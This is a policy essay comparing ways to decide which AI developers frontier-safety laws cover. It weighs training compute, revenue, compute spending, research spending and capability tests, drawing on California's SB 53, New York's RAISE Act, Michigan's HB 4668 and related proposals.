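For part of 2025, drafts of SB 53 would have required every company that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety framework, whatever its revenue. Legislators added a revenue threshold in July and raised it fivefold in September. They and their supporters wanted to exempt small companies, and some of their arguments are much stronger than others.

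### The argument for high, simple thresholds

The argument starts from the claim that catastrophic risk comes mainly from the most capable models, which usually took the most computing to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its July 16 analysis of SB 53, attributed progress in AI mostly to "scaling", or using more resources for training. If that is right, a high threshold for training compute would cover the models that pose most of the risk, and a regulator could leave thousands of others alone.

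Companies at that level also tend to be rich. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, wrote in July that the companies above 10^26 operations were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train the most advanced models. A start-up with twelve employees can't spend that much, so a high compute threshold exempts it without anyone having to define "small", and the start-up can tell it is exempt without a lawyer.

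Compliance also burdens smaller companies more, because much of its cost is the same whatever a company's size. If writing a framework and doing the testing behind it cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and half of revenue for one with $10 million. A law with that effect could protect the largest developers from competition, even if nobody intended it to.

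A developer also needs to know before training whether the law will bind it, because some precautions, such as securing a model's weights against theft, are useless if they come late. A company budgets the compute for a training run in advance, but it can't know how a model will score on tests of dangerous abilities until the model exists. This is the hardest part of the case to rebut, though it favours the compute test over the revenue test. Under a revenue test, a company that starts a long training run in 2026 and releases the model in early 2028 will be bound or not depending on its 2027 sales, which it can only guess when it starts.

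Anthropic wrote in its letter supporting the bill that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reprinted the letter in its September 11 analysis. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes a related reason to keep the law modest, which is that California is starting with transparency to gather evidence for later regulation without halting the development of a valuable technology.

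Most of these arguments support the compute test. They give much less support to the revenue test, which affects only companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations, and so doesn't affect the start-up with twelve employees. If Wiener was right about what those companies spend, a $5 million framework would add at most a few percent to the cost of a training run. The actual cost could be lower, since each developer decides how much its framework commits it to.

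A defender of the revenue test could reply that investors gave the company that money to buy computing power, that experienced safety staff are scarce, and that a penalty of up to $1 million per violation would hurt a company with no sales. These are real burdens, but they seem small compared with the cost of the training run.

In its letter, Anthropic also argued that without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models would have growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete. The exemption raises a similar concern, because a rival with a powerful model and little revenue can compete with Anthropic while skipping the work that SB 53 requires of the company.

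### What the governor's working group recommended

SB 53 had a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, also by Wiener. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He warned that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and adds a revenue test. SB 1047 imposed far heavier duties, including a shutdown capability and outside audits, which helps explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. But his worry about small models applies to SB 53 at least as much.

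After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group's final report, published in June 2025, compared four kinds of threshold by what each measures.

| What the threshold measures | Example | When the developer knows the answer | Main weakness |
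|---|---|---|---|
| The company, such as its headcount or revenue | US workplace-safety rules that partly exempt firms with ten or fewer employees | Before training | Misses small firms with risky models; catches big firms in other industries that are only trying out AI |
| The cost of building the model, including training compute | The 10^26 threshold | Before training | Predicts risk poorly and needs frequent updating |
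| The model's own properties, such as test results | A score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | After training | Experts don't agree on which tests to trust |
| The model's effect on the world | The EU's threshold of 45 million monthly users for online platforms | After release | Developers may not know, especially if they publish the weights |

The group's basic advice was to match the threshold to the law's purpose. If legislators want to encourage start-ups, exempting small businesses by headcount or revenue may be appropriate. If they want to prevent misuse of dangerous abilities, they should look at how models perform on tests for them.

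The group was sceptical of company size as a general test for AI, citing DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that built an influential model. It thought compute thresholds worked best as an easy first filter for finding developers who might deserve closer attention, and advised against relying on them alone. It also wanted legislators to be able to change a threshold's metric as well as its value. The group worried about thresholds that outsiders can't check, and pointed to an earlier New York AI law under which companies judged for themselves whether they were covered and compliance was very low.

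The working group gave some support to using the revenue test to protect start-ups, but almost none to using it to measure danger. SB 53 has both purposes, and much of the argument over its thresholds comes from people emphasising one or the other.

### How California's line moved in 2025

The bill that reached the committee in July defined a large developer by compute alone through 2026, after which the Attorney General would have set the definition by regulation. The committee liked this flexibility because its members expected training to become more efficient, which might let developers build a model capable of catastrophic harm with less compute. They also thought the Attorney General might eventually want to base the definition on capabilities or money instead.

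That power would not have let the Attorney General extend the definition to less well-resourced developers, or to ones well behind the frontier, however dangerous their models looked. The office would have had to send the Legislature a proposal for managing the risk and wait for a new act.

On July 16 Wiener agreed to add a revenue test of $100 million. According to the committee's July analysis, Anthropic had recently used that figure in its own proposal, and the change would avoid undue burdens on smaller start-ups. The committee also presented the amendment as a response to the working group's criticism that compute is a poor guide to risk. That is a strange justification, because a revenue test doesn't make compute a better guide. It only exempts some of the companies the compute threshold covered, using a measure of company size that the working group's report advised against.

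The July amendments also appear to have removed a draft finding that the 10^26 threshold caught "only highly resourced developers". That would make sense, because if the finding had been true, a revenue test would have exempted almost no additional developers.

In September Wiener narrowed the bill again. The committee attributed this round of changes to "opposition concerns".

| | Bill before July 16 | After the July amendments | From September 5 |
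|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Revenue test | None | Above $100 million | Above $500 million |
| Companies above the compute test but below the revenue test | No such group | No duties | Light duties, including a short transparency report and incident reports |
| Who could change the definitions | Attorney General, from 2027 | Attorney General, from 2027 | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
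| Independent audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | Not yet specified | $10 million | $1 million |

Wiener's September version raised the revenue threshold for full safety frameworks but gave lighter duties to every developer above 10^26 operations. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue would have needed a full framework under the July version and now has only the lighter duties. One with $50 million would have had no duties under the July version and now has to publish a transparency report and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

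It isn't clear who wanted the $500 million threshold. The trade groups that opposed SB 53 unless it was amended, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, wanted to remove its size test. They argued that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size", and quoted the working group on DeepSeek in support. These groups represent large technology companies, which would benefit if smaller rivals had to follow the same rules, though that doesn't make the argument about DeepSeek wrong. They also wanted lower penalties and 60 days to fix violations, so they probably wanted a broader but weaker law.

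The successive digests in CalMatters' record of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), show that the same round of changes removed both the audits and the Attorney General's power to change the definitions. Losing that power may matter more in the long run than the jump to $500 million, because legislators can no longer count on anyone else to correct an outdated number.

### How many models lie above each line

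Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI models, identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took more than 10^25 operations to train. The list runs to about mid-2025. Epoch's researchers built it by checking recent releases from companies with enough chips, the top scorers on standard benchmarks, and the most-downloaded large open models. They believed another 22 models were below 10^25 but could not confidently rule them out.

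The 33 models came from about a dozen developers. Most were very large companies, such as Google, Meta and ByteDance, but the developers also included the French company Mistral and the start-up Inflection. By 2025, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP therefore no longer covered only very large companies, which helps to explain why France wanted the EU to raise it.

Some of Epoch's estimates are much better than others. Where a developer discloses the size of the model and of its training data, or the chips it used and for how long, the estimate is simple arithmetic. Otherwise Epoch often estimates from benchmark scores, reasoning that models with similar scores from around the same time probably took similar amounts of computing. When it tested this method on models whose true figures it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations,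 but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put the model above the European threshold.

Only two models on the list have an estimate above 10^26. xAI's Grok-3 is at 4.6 × 10^26, which Epoch calls a high-precision estimate, based on training time, available hardware and public statements by xAI and Elon Musk. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is at 1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch calls speculative and which could plausibly be anywhere from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25, would be above the American threshold if Epoch's figure were too low by its typical error. Eight more models on the list have no numerical estimate, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

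These figures contradict the claim, sometimes made in discussions of SB 53, that no model has yet passed 10^26. The claim is understandable, since developers rarely publish the training compute of their best models, and a cautious reader could discount the estimate for Claude Opus 4. The estimate for Grok-3 is much harder to dismiss, because Epoch used one of its better methods and the result would have to be more than 4.6 times too high for the model to fall below 10^26.

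### Why the two tests drift apart

The computing used to train the largest models has grown quickly. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. Grok-3, released in February 2025, took about 22 times as many, roughly a fivefold increase each year. The committee's analyses repeat a projection from the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey by nearly 100 experts, that some models would use about 100 times as much computing in 2026 as models did in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030.

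Starting from GPT-4, that projection would put the largest models at about 2 × 10^27 operations in 2026 and 2 × 10^29 in 2030. The 10^26 threshold, which legislators set at the frontier, was almost five times GPT-4's total in 2023. It would be about a twentieth of the largest model's total in 2026 and about a two-thousandth in 2030.

The number of models above the 10^26 threshold should grow as well. Nearly two years passed between GPT-4, the earliest model on Epoch's list, and Grok-3, the first to pass 10^26 on its estimates. If models pass 10^26 at the same pace as they passed 10^25, about 33 will be above it by the middle of 2027. This crude extrapolation from two dates could easily be off by a year in either direction. Developers might also use more of their computing to run models than to train them, which would slow the growth. Still, the number seems very unlikely to stay in single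 digits.

Falling prices have the same effect. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch estimates that it used about 3.4 × 10^25 operations. If the cost was between $20 million and $40 million, a model that just reached 10^26 would have cost roughly $60 million to $120 million at the same price. That is well below the hundreds of millions Wiener had in mind, though his figure fits Grok-3 well enough. If computing then gets 30% cheaper each year, the same run would cost $20 million to $40 million after three years, which many start-ups can raise.

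Cheaper computing makes the compute threshold easier to reach, but not the $500 million revenue threshold. Over time, more companies will pass the compute test while falling far short of the revenue test, and the law's middle tier, where it was hard to find any company in 2025, will grow.

As a result, more small companies will owe transparency reports and incident reports for models far behind the frontier, the kind of burden legislators said they wanted to avoid. At the same time, the developers who owe a safety framework will make up a shrinking share of those above 10^26. Raising the compute threshold would fix only the first problem. Fixing the second would mean lowering the revenue threshold or replacing it, perhaps with a test based on spending.

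Which of the two matters more depends on whether a model's danger is relative or absolute. Those who think it is relative can argue that by 2028 a model trained with 10^26 operations will be ordinary, people who want to misuse AI will have better options, and defenders will have prepared for stronger models. The working group encouraged this reasoning by telling policymakers to consider marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what society already faces. On this view, the compute threshold should rise with the frontier, and exempting companies behind the frontier adds little risk.

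Those who judge danger by what a model can do, regardless of other models, will answer that a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen is just as dangerous in 2028 as it was in 2026, and that far more people can afford to build it. Stronger models elsewhere don't make the cheap one much less dangerous if they have safeguards and it has none. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk fits this view better, because it is based on deaths and dollar damage and doesn't consider what other models can do.

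In finding (n) of the act, which AGORA reproduces, the Legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models, and models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and could call for another law. The July draft had an almost identical sentence and also required the Attorney General to report promptly to the Legislature on this danger. The committee's September summary of the bill no longer lists that requirement, though the Department of Technology's yearly review of the definitions remains.

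The finding also depends on someone noticing when a small model becomes dangerous. California does not require incident reports from a company that has never trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and it only encourages even frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models. The first sign of danger would probably have to come from outside testers or from the harm itself.

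## The case for drawing the line by spending or by company

Critics of the revenue test would rather look at what a company spends on AI. Revenue measures what customers paid a company last year, but the catastrophes that SB 53 defines would come from what a laboratory has built, how well it guards the model's weights and how its own staff use the model. All of these can go wrong before the company sells anything.

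Because California's threshold depends only on the preceding year's revenue, the delay can be long. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model above 10^26 operations in December 2027, uses it in-house through 2028 to write code and help design a successor, and earns its first $600 million in 2029. It would not have to publish a safety framework until January 1, 2030. For two years, the law would not require a published plan for dealing with theft of the weights or loss of control of the model. Few outsiders would have examined the model while it had no customers.

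An AI developer can spend heavily on training while earning little, because investors pay for training long before customers do. *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, by Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, says New York originally chose a spending test because most AI developers do not yet have significant revenue. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* names Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's start-up, as a developer that New York's test might reach and California's revenue test would miss. A company that gives away its model weights can also have millions of users and no revenue.

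Defenders of the revenue test can reply that sales roughly track users, and that a model no outsider can reach can't help an outsider build a weapon. That is a good argument about misuse, as long as nobody steals the weights, but a weak one about a model that escapes control inside the company. SB 53 requires a framework to cover the risks of internal use, so the legislature accepted that an unsold model can be dangerous.

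### New York's original test

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March 2025, defined large developers by their spending on computing. A large developer was one that had trained at least one frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million and had spent over $100 million in total on computing for its frontier models. A frontier model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, or one distilled from such a model.

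Together, these definitions made the $5 million figure matter only for distillation. A developer with one ordinary frontier model had already spent more than $100 million on it and so met both conditions. A company that only distilled other firms' models could also meet both, for example by spending $6 million on each of twenty models, for a total of $120 million. A company that spent $4 million on each of thirty distilled models would reach the same total but fall outside the law, because no single model cost more than $5 million.

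The final version of the New York State Senate's bill, which both houses passed in June 2025, moved the $5 million figure into the definition of a distilled frontier model and kept the $100 million total. It required developers to make a reasonable estimate of computing costs from average published US cloud prices at the start of training, rather than from invoices. A company that owned its chips, or trained abroad on cheap electricity, would therefore have used the same prices as one that rented in Virginia. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) notes that the test would also have reached Chinese developers, which generally have lower revenue.

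The $100 million test counted only spending on final training runs, so a laboratory that spent $2 billion on experiments and $90 million on its final run would have been exempt. So would one that trained two models at $90 million each, because neither model cost enough to count as a frontier model. The total had no time limit, so a developer that passed $100 million would have stayed a large developer even if it stopped training. In California, by contrast, a company drops out of the top tier when its revenue falls below the threshold.

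The bill also differed in counting in-house use of a model as deployment, except for training, development and evaluation. A laboratory that ran its model internally to trade on financial markets would have needed to publish a framework first, even if it had no customers. It is less clear whether using the model to help build its successor counted, since the exception for development refers only to the model itself.

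Gounardes's first version went further. It required a company about to cross the line for the first time to publish a framework, without the testing sections, before training began. It also required large developers to report their total compute cost to the Attorney General each year, and set maximum penalties at 5% of that cost for a first violation and 15% for later ones. Legislators removed the early framework and the cost report, and replaced the percentages with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. The maximums are the same under both versions for a developer that has spent $200 million on compute. A developer that had spent $1 billion would have faced up to $50 million for a first violation under the percentages, but it would also have had a good reason to report a low cost.

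### Why New York switched to revenue

New York governors can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators then pass agreed changes to it. Governor Kathy Hochul opened talks with a text nearly identical to California's, according to City & State. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes a reported threat to substitute that text or veto the bill. The sponsors, Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, won back the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, a requirement for more detailed frameworks and a new state office, but lost the spending test and the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, 2025, and the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

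The main reason for the revenue test was consistency with California. The National Law Review traces the $500 million figure to Hochul's negotiations to match California's law and create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her approval message, in which she objects that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her objection was to the bill as a whole, and a $100 million spending threshold is no vaguer than a $500 million revenue threshold. Hochul does not appear to have argued publicly that revenue indicates risk better than spending does.

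Industry pressure probably mattered too, though it is hard to tie it to this change. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against this and other New York bills. Berman and Oberfield say technology companies persuaded the governor to soften the bill. Neither account identifies the spending test as a target.

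MultiState concluded that both versions of the RAISE Act cover the most advanced developers, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the change as narrowing the class of large developers. Both are right, because the established laboratories are covered under either version and the developers no longer covered are those that spend heavily on training but sell little.

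### Michigan's bill and an Illinois variant

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025), introduced in June by Republican representative Sarah Lightner, defines large developers by the dollar value of the computing they use and sets no operations threshold. A large developer must have developed one foundation model using at least $5 million of computing and, within the past 12 months, one or more foundation models using at least $100 million of computing in total. The bill values computing at the US cloud prices prevailing when it was used.

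Michigan's test adds up what a company spent training models over the past 12 months. A company that trained two models at $60 million each in one year would therefore be a large developer in Michigan, but would have been exempt under New York's test. A company that trained one $150 million model eighteen months ago, and little since, would no longer be covered in Michigan but would still have been covered in New York. Because of the 12-month window, a company that trains large models only every second year could move in and out of Michigan's law.

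The duties in Michigan's bill would suit a laboratory with no product. Every 90 days, a covered developer would have to report on whichever of its models, "whether deployed or not", would pose the highest level of each catastrophic risk without safeguards, if that level has changed. It would also need an outside audit every year. The bill had some support in both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025), but it moved slowly. MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4668* (2025) shows it going to a third committee in September 2025, with no floor vote listed by March 2026.

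A cost threshold can also widen a law's coverage if it is an alternative to a compute threshold. One Illinois bill, unlike the state's enacted SB 315, defines a frontier model as any model that takes more than 10^26 operations or costs more than $100 million in computing. New York required both, so models that met only one condition were exempt.

### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose looking beyond the cost of training runs and regulating the firm. Their sample trigger would cover a company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only spending on broad models meant to reason about as well as people, or better, would count. Including planned spending would remove most of the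 delay that the revenue test creates, since a company would be covered in the year it expected to reach the threshold.

The case for drawing the line by spending or by company starts from the weaknesses of compute thresholds. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a question before answering. The smaller o1-mini beat many much larger models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train. These models also perform better when given more computing power while answering, which a count of training compute leaves out. New York's original test had the same weakness, because it measured the cost of the final training run and nothing after it.

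Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect training compute to become harder to measure. If a model keeps learning after release, it is unclear whether all the computing used to run it counts as training. If a covered model produces a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold, legislators would have to decide whether the new model is also covered. States could answer differently, so a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

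Their more basic argument is that some risks come from the company rather than from any particular model. A company might let a foreign government steal a training method, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish its own oversight committee. A rule about models would miss all three. Their comparison is with banks, which American regulators supervise partly as institutions because their products change quickly and a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, by contrast, because a drug doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

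Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Under SB 53, a developer must decide when it has changed a model enough to require new disclosures. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that covered companies report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities they have found in any of their systems, and again whenever they make a decision likely to increase those abilities substantially, whether or not they call the result a new model.

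SB 53 already regulates companies in part, because its framework covers a company's internal governance and security as well as its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that combining a trigger based partly on models with duties for the whole company could be a sensible intermediate step. They don't discuss revenue as a trigger, but revenue is also a fact about a company, so their argument for regulating companies does not by itself count against it. The case against revenue depends on the separate point that sales are a poor measure of what a laboratory is building.

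### Four invented companies

The table applies the tests to four hypothetical developers, each of which trained its largest model within the past year. It uses an assumed cloud price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, which is within the range that Anthropic's comments on Claude 3.7 Sonnet imply. The conglomerate's research budget is $4 billion, most of it for other products. The consortium is a group of private universities in New York State doing academic research on a public supercomputer.

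| | Funded laboratory | Conglomerate | University consortium | Established laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue last year | None | $60 billion | $9 billion across its members | $8 billion |
| Training compute, largest model | 3 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 |
| Cost of that computing | $210 million | $84 million | $105 million | $1.4 billion |
| Yearly spending on general-purpose AI research | $700 million | $300 million | $130 million | $6 billion |
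| Must it publish a framework under the revenue test? | No | Yes | In California, if its members count as one developer; exempt in New York | Yes |
| Under New York's compute-spending test, as passed in 2025? | Yes | No | No, exempt | Yes |
| Under Michigan's compute-spending test? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Under a research-spending test of $1 billion? | No | No | No | Yes |

The revenue test requires a framework from the conglomerate, whose model took about a sixteenth of the computing that the established laboratory used. It exempts the funded laboratory, although that laboratory's model is larger than the conglomerate's. The critics' main point is that the compute-spending tests would instead cover the funded laboratory and exempt the conglomerate.

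A research-spending threshold of $1 billion covers only established laboratories. It misses the well-funded company with no sales, the same case that makes revenue look like a poor measure. That company would be covered if the threshold were $500 million, or if it planned to spend over $1 billion this year. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the amount only as an illustration, but they want a high threshold to spare start-ups and to concentrate scarce government expertise on a few American firms, which they counted in 2025 as five to ten. The choice of threshold depends on whether one worries more about missing a well-funded laboratory, which favors a lower figure, or about spreading the regulator too thin.

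Whether the law covers the consortium depends mostly on exemptions. Michigan's bill does not exempt universities and values computing at market prices, so free computing time on a public machine would count as $105 million in spending.

A legislature could use both revenue and spending, counting a frontier developer as large if it had either more than $500 million in revenue or more than $100 million in compute costs. This would add funded laboratories that spend heavily on compute but fall short of the revenue threshold, while still covering every developer the present law covers. New York's negotiators could have kept both tests, but they replaced one with the other.

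### Objections to a spending test

Compute spending is only slightly harder to verify than compute itself, which *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's CSET, describes as "relatively straightforward to define, measure, and verify". The cost is the number of chip-hours times a price, and a developer needs much the same records to estimate its operations. The price does leave room for argument. A run of 40 million chip-hours costs $80 million at $2 an hour and $120 million at $3, so a developer could end up on either side of the line depending on whether it used average hourly list prices or discounted long-term contract prices.

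Research spending is much harder to check than revenue. It includes salaries, data and abandoned experiments, and the sample definition depends on what the work was meant to achieve. An Attorney General could find revenue in a company's ordinary accounts, but "AI research and development" in this sense isn't a standard accounting line. Outsiders can't see a private company's revenue either, so revenue's advantage matters mostly to officials with the power to demand records. Gounardes's yearly cost report would have helped those officials.

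A company might also split its spending among subsidiaries to keep each one below the line. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts already treat commonly controlled firms as one in banking, bankruptcy and labour law. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that an evasion would be obvious. SB 53 already counts affiliates' revenue together, and the same rule could apply to spending.

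**A conglomerate's research budget is mostly unrelated to AI.** The sample definition excludes obvious cases such as a car maker's engine research, but shared costs are harder to classify. Suppose the conglomerate in the table also spends $1.5 billion a year on data centres that its language-model team shares with its advertising business. If accountants assign half of that to language models, covered spending is $1.05 billion and the company is over the line. If they assign a tenth, it is $450 million. A compute-spending test mostly avoids this problem because it is based on the cost of particular training runs. The revenue test works worse for conglomerates than either spending test, since it counts all of a group's sales.

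**As computing gets cheaper, a fixed spending threshold exempts larger models.** If prices fall 30% a year, the funded laboratory's $210 million run would cost about $72 million after three years, and a newcomer could train an equally large model without meeting New York's original test. Anyone who judges a model's danger relative to the frontier should welcome that. Legislators added a $100 million condition to SB 1047 for roughly this reason, after critics warned that falling prices would make ordinary models subject to a fixed compute threshold. Anyone who judges danger in absolute terms should want the spending threshold to fall along with computing prices. Always calculating costs at 2025 prices would have the same effect, but that would amount to a compute threshold expressed in dollars.

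A research-spending threshold should become outdated more slowly than a compute threshold, because laboratories tend to spend any savings on more computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect it to need updating less often, arguing that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. That seems plausible for the list of companies but less so for their budgets, which have grown so fast that a $1 billion threshold could soon cover many more firms than it did in 2025.

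Ball and Ramakrishnan take most seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to cheap models from companies well behind the frontier. They think the leading companies would still need special rules, but they write that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate everyone else. They put more hope in public investment to protect critical infrastructure than in strict limits on possessing or using powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. A test of a company's size or budget is unlikely to find a dangerous model that was cheap to make. Even New York's distillation clause, which could have counted a $6 million model, applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total.

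## The case for drawing the line by capability

A dangerous model that cost little to train could fall below a compute threshold as easily as a revenue or spending threshold. The direct way to find such a model is to test what it can do. Under a capability trigger, a developer would need a safety framework if its model could, for example, guide a novice through making a pathogen, regardless of the computing used in training or the developer's revenue.

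### The veto and Hooker's critique

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) describes a choice between counting cost and computations and evaluating "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". His warning about smaller, specialised models is an argument about capability. But he also complained that the bill did not account for whether a system works in high-risk settings, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, which all concern how people use a model. A capability test would bind a laboratory whose model could design a pathogen, even if nobody had asked it to, while a test of use would bind a hospital that let a mediocre model decide which patients to treat first. Newsom did not choose between the two or suggest a threshold of his own.

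Sara Hooker, who led a research laboratory at the AI developer Cohere, had made the technical case two months earlier in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that compute is a poor guide to risk, partly because small models keep overtaking large ones. She tracked the best model with up to 13 billion parameters submitted each day to a public ranking of open models, and found that the average score of these models rose from 38.59% to 77.15% in two years. She also cites Aya 23 8B, which easily outperforms the older BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters.

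This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the laws count operations, not parameters. Training a small model on twenty times as much text can take as much computing as training a model twenty times its size. The ranking also doesn't measure dangerous skills.

Hooker's point about prediction is harder to answer. Scaling laws are formulas that relate training compute to a model's error in predicting the next word. They are much less useful for predicting when a model will acquire a particular ability. Skill at writing code has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other skills have improved erratically. Legislators therefore can't use a formula to calculate how many operations it takes to train a model that can help make a weapon, and Hooker found that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a higher or lower figure.

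A compute threshold for biological models can be both too broad and too easy to avoid. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration revoked in 2025, set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it sixfold without clearly posing more risk than its predecessors. A developer could also have avoided the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. SB 53 applies only to foundation models, which excludes most specialised models, so lowering its 10^26 threshold would not address Newsom's worry about them.

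Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with a ranking. Regulators would score each year's models on an index of several measures, including compute, and examine the top 5% to 10%. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on her essay, also recommends thresholds that change over time. Cohere trains models, so it has a stake in where regulators draw the line. A ranking would keep up with the technology, but a developer could not know before training whether its model would make the list, since that depends on what its competitors release. A ranking also fits the view that danger is relative to the frontier. If every model released in 2029 could help with a bioweapon, only the top tenth would get scrutiny.

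### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding better training methods and cleaner data, so a developer needs fewer operations each year to reach a given level of ability. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites an estimate that the cost of training a model at GPT-4's level falls about fourfold a year, through better algorithms and cheaper chips combined. Only the better algorithms weaken a compute threshold, because cheaper chips let more developers reach 10^26 operations without changing what a model trained with that many can do.

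Neither California nor the EU adjusts its count of training compute for better algorithms, so an operation in 2026 counts the same as one in 2023, although it produces more capability. The Commission and California's legislature could lower their thresholds to compensate, but it isn't obvious that they should. A lower threshold would keep the law aimed at the same level of capability, but it would also cover more small developers each year, which is the argument for raising it.

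One alternative is to count effective compute, meaning the operations a model would have needed to reach the same performance without algorithmic progress. Regulators would need a performance test to convert actual operations into effective compute, so they would still be testing capability. Researchers don't agree on which test to use.

*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, adds that thresholds give developers another reason to use less compute. The effect is probably small, because firms already save millions of dollars by training efficiently, and start-ups short of chips already have a reason to economize.

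### Distillation

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, lets a student model come close to its teacher's capability with much less computing. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that one company could train both and keep the student's training below 10^25 operations.

On the natural reading of California's definition, neither its compute count nor the EU's includes the teacher's training, and only the EU's includes the compute used to generate private answers. The European rule therefore covers a student model only when its developer generates a lot of private data. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets the guidelines more broadly, adding the original model's compute to that of any distilled or quantised version. This makes sense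 for quantised models, which keep the original weights but store them less precisely to make the model cheaper to run. For a student with new weights, the Commission's annex is the better authority, and it excludes the teacher's training.

Distillation spreads dangerous abilities more readily than it creates them, because a student model learns mostly what its teacher can already do. Some developer must first have built the more capable model, probably with a great deal of computing. A law that covers that developer gives some warning of what student models will soon be able to do, but it places no duty on the developers of those models.

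### Computing spent when people use the model

A developer or user can also improve a model's answers after training by letting it reason at greater length, or by having it make many attempts and keeping the best. This takes inference compute, the computing a model uses when it runs. Ord reports research suggesting that ten times as much inference compute on a task often helps as much as three to ten times as much pre-training compute. From this he takes a rule of thumb:

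Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations and a user gives it 10,000 times the usual computing for a task. At an exchange rate of 0.7, the model should perform about as well as one trained with 10^27 operations, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The estimate falls to 10^26 at the bottom of the exchange rate's range and rises to 10^28 at the top.

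Ord qualifies his own example by noting that many methods of using more inference compute stop helping after a point, and that getting past that point takes skilled research. The gains are largest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and smaller elsewhere. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) models the trade-off and predicts that exponentially rising inference compute will bring the same kind of diminishing returns as pre-training.

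Heavy inference also costs money with every answer. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer that uses 10,000 times the computing costs $100. A company could not give such answers to millions of customers for free, but someone planning an attack could easily pay for a few crucial ones. Cost is therefore a weak protection against the rare user who poses a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

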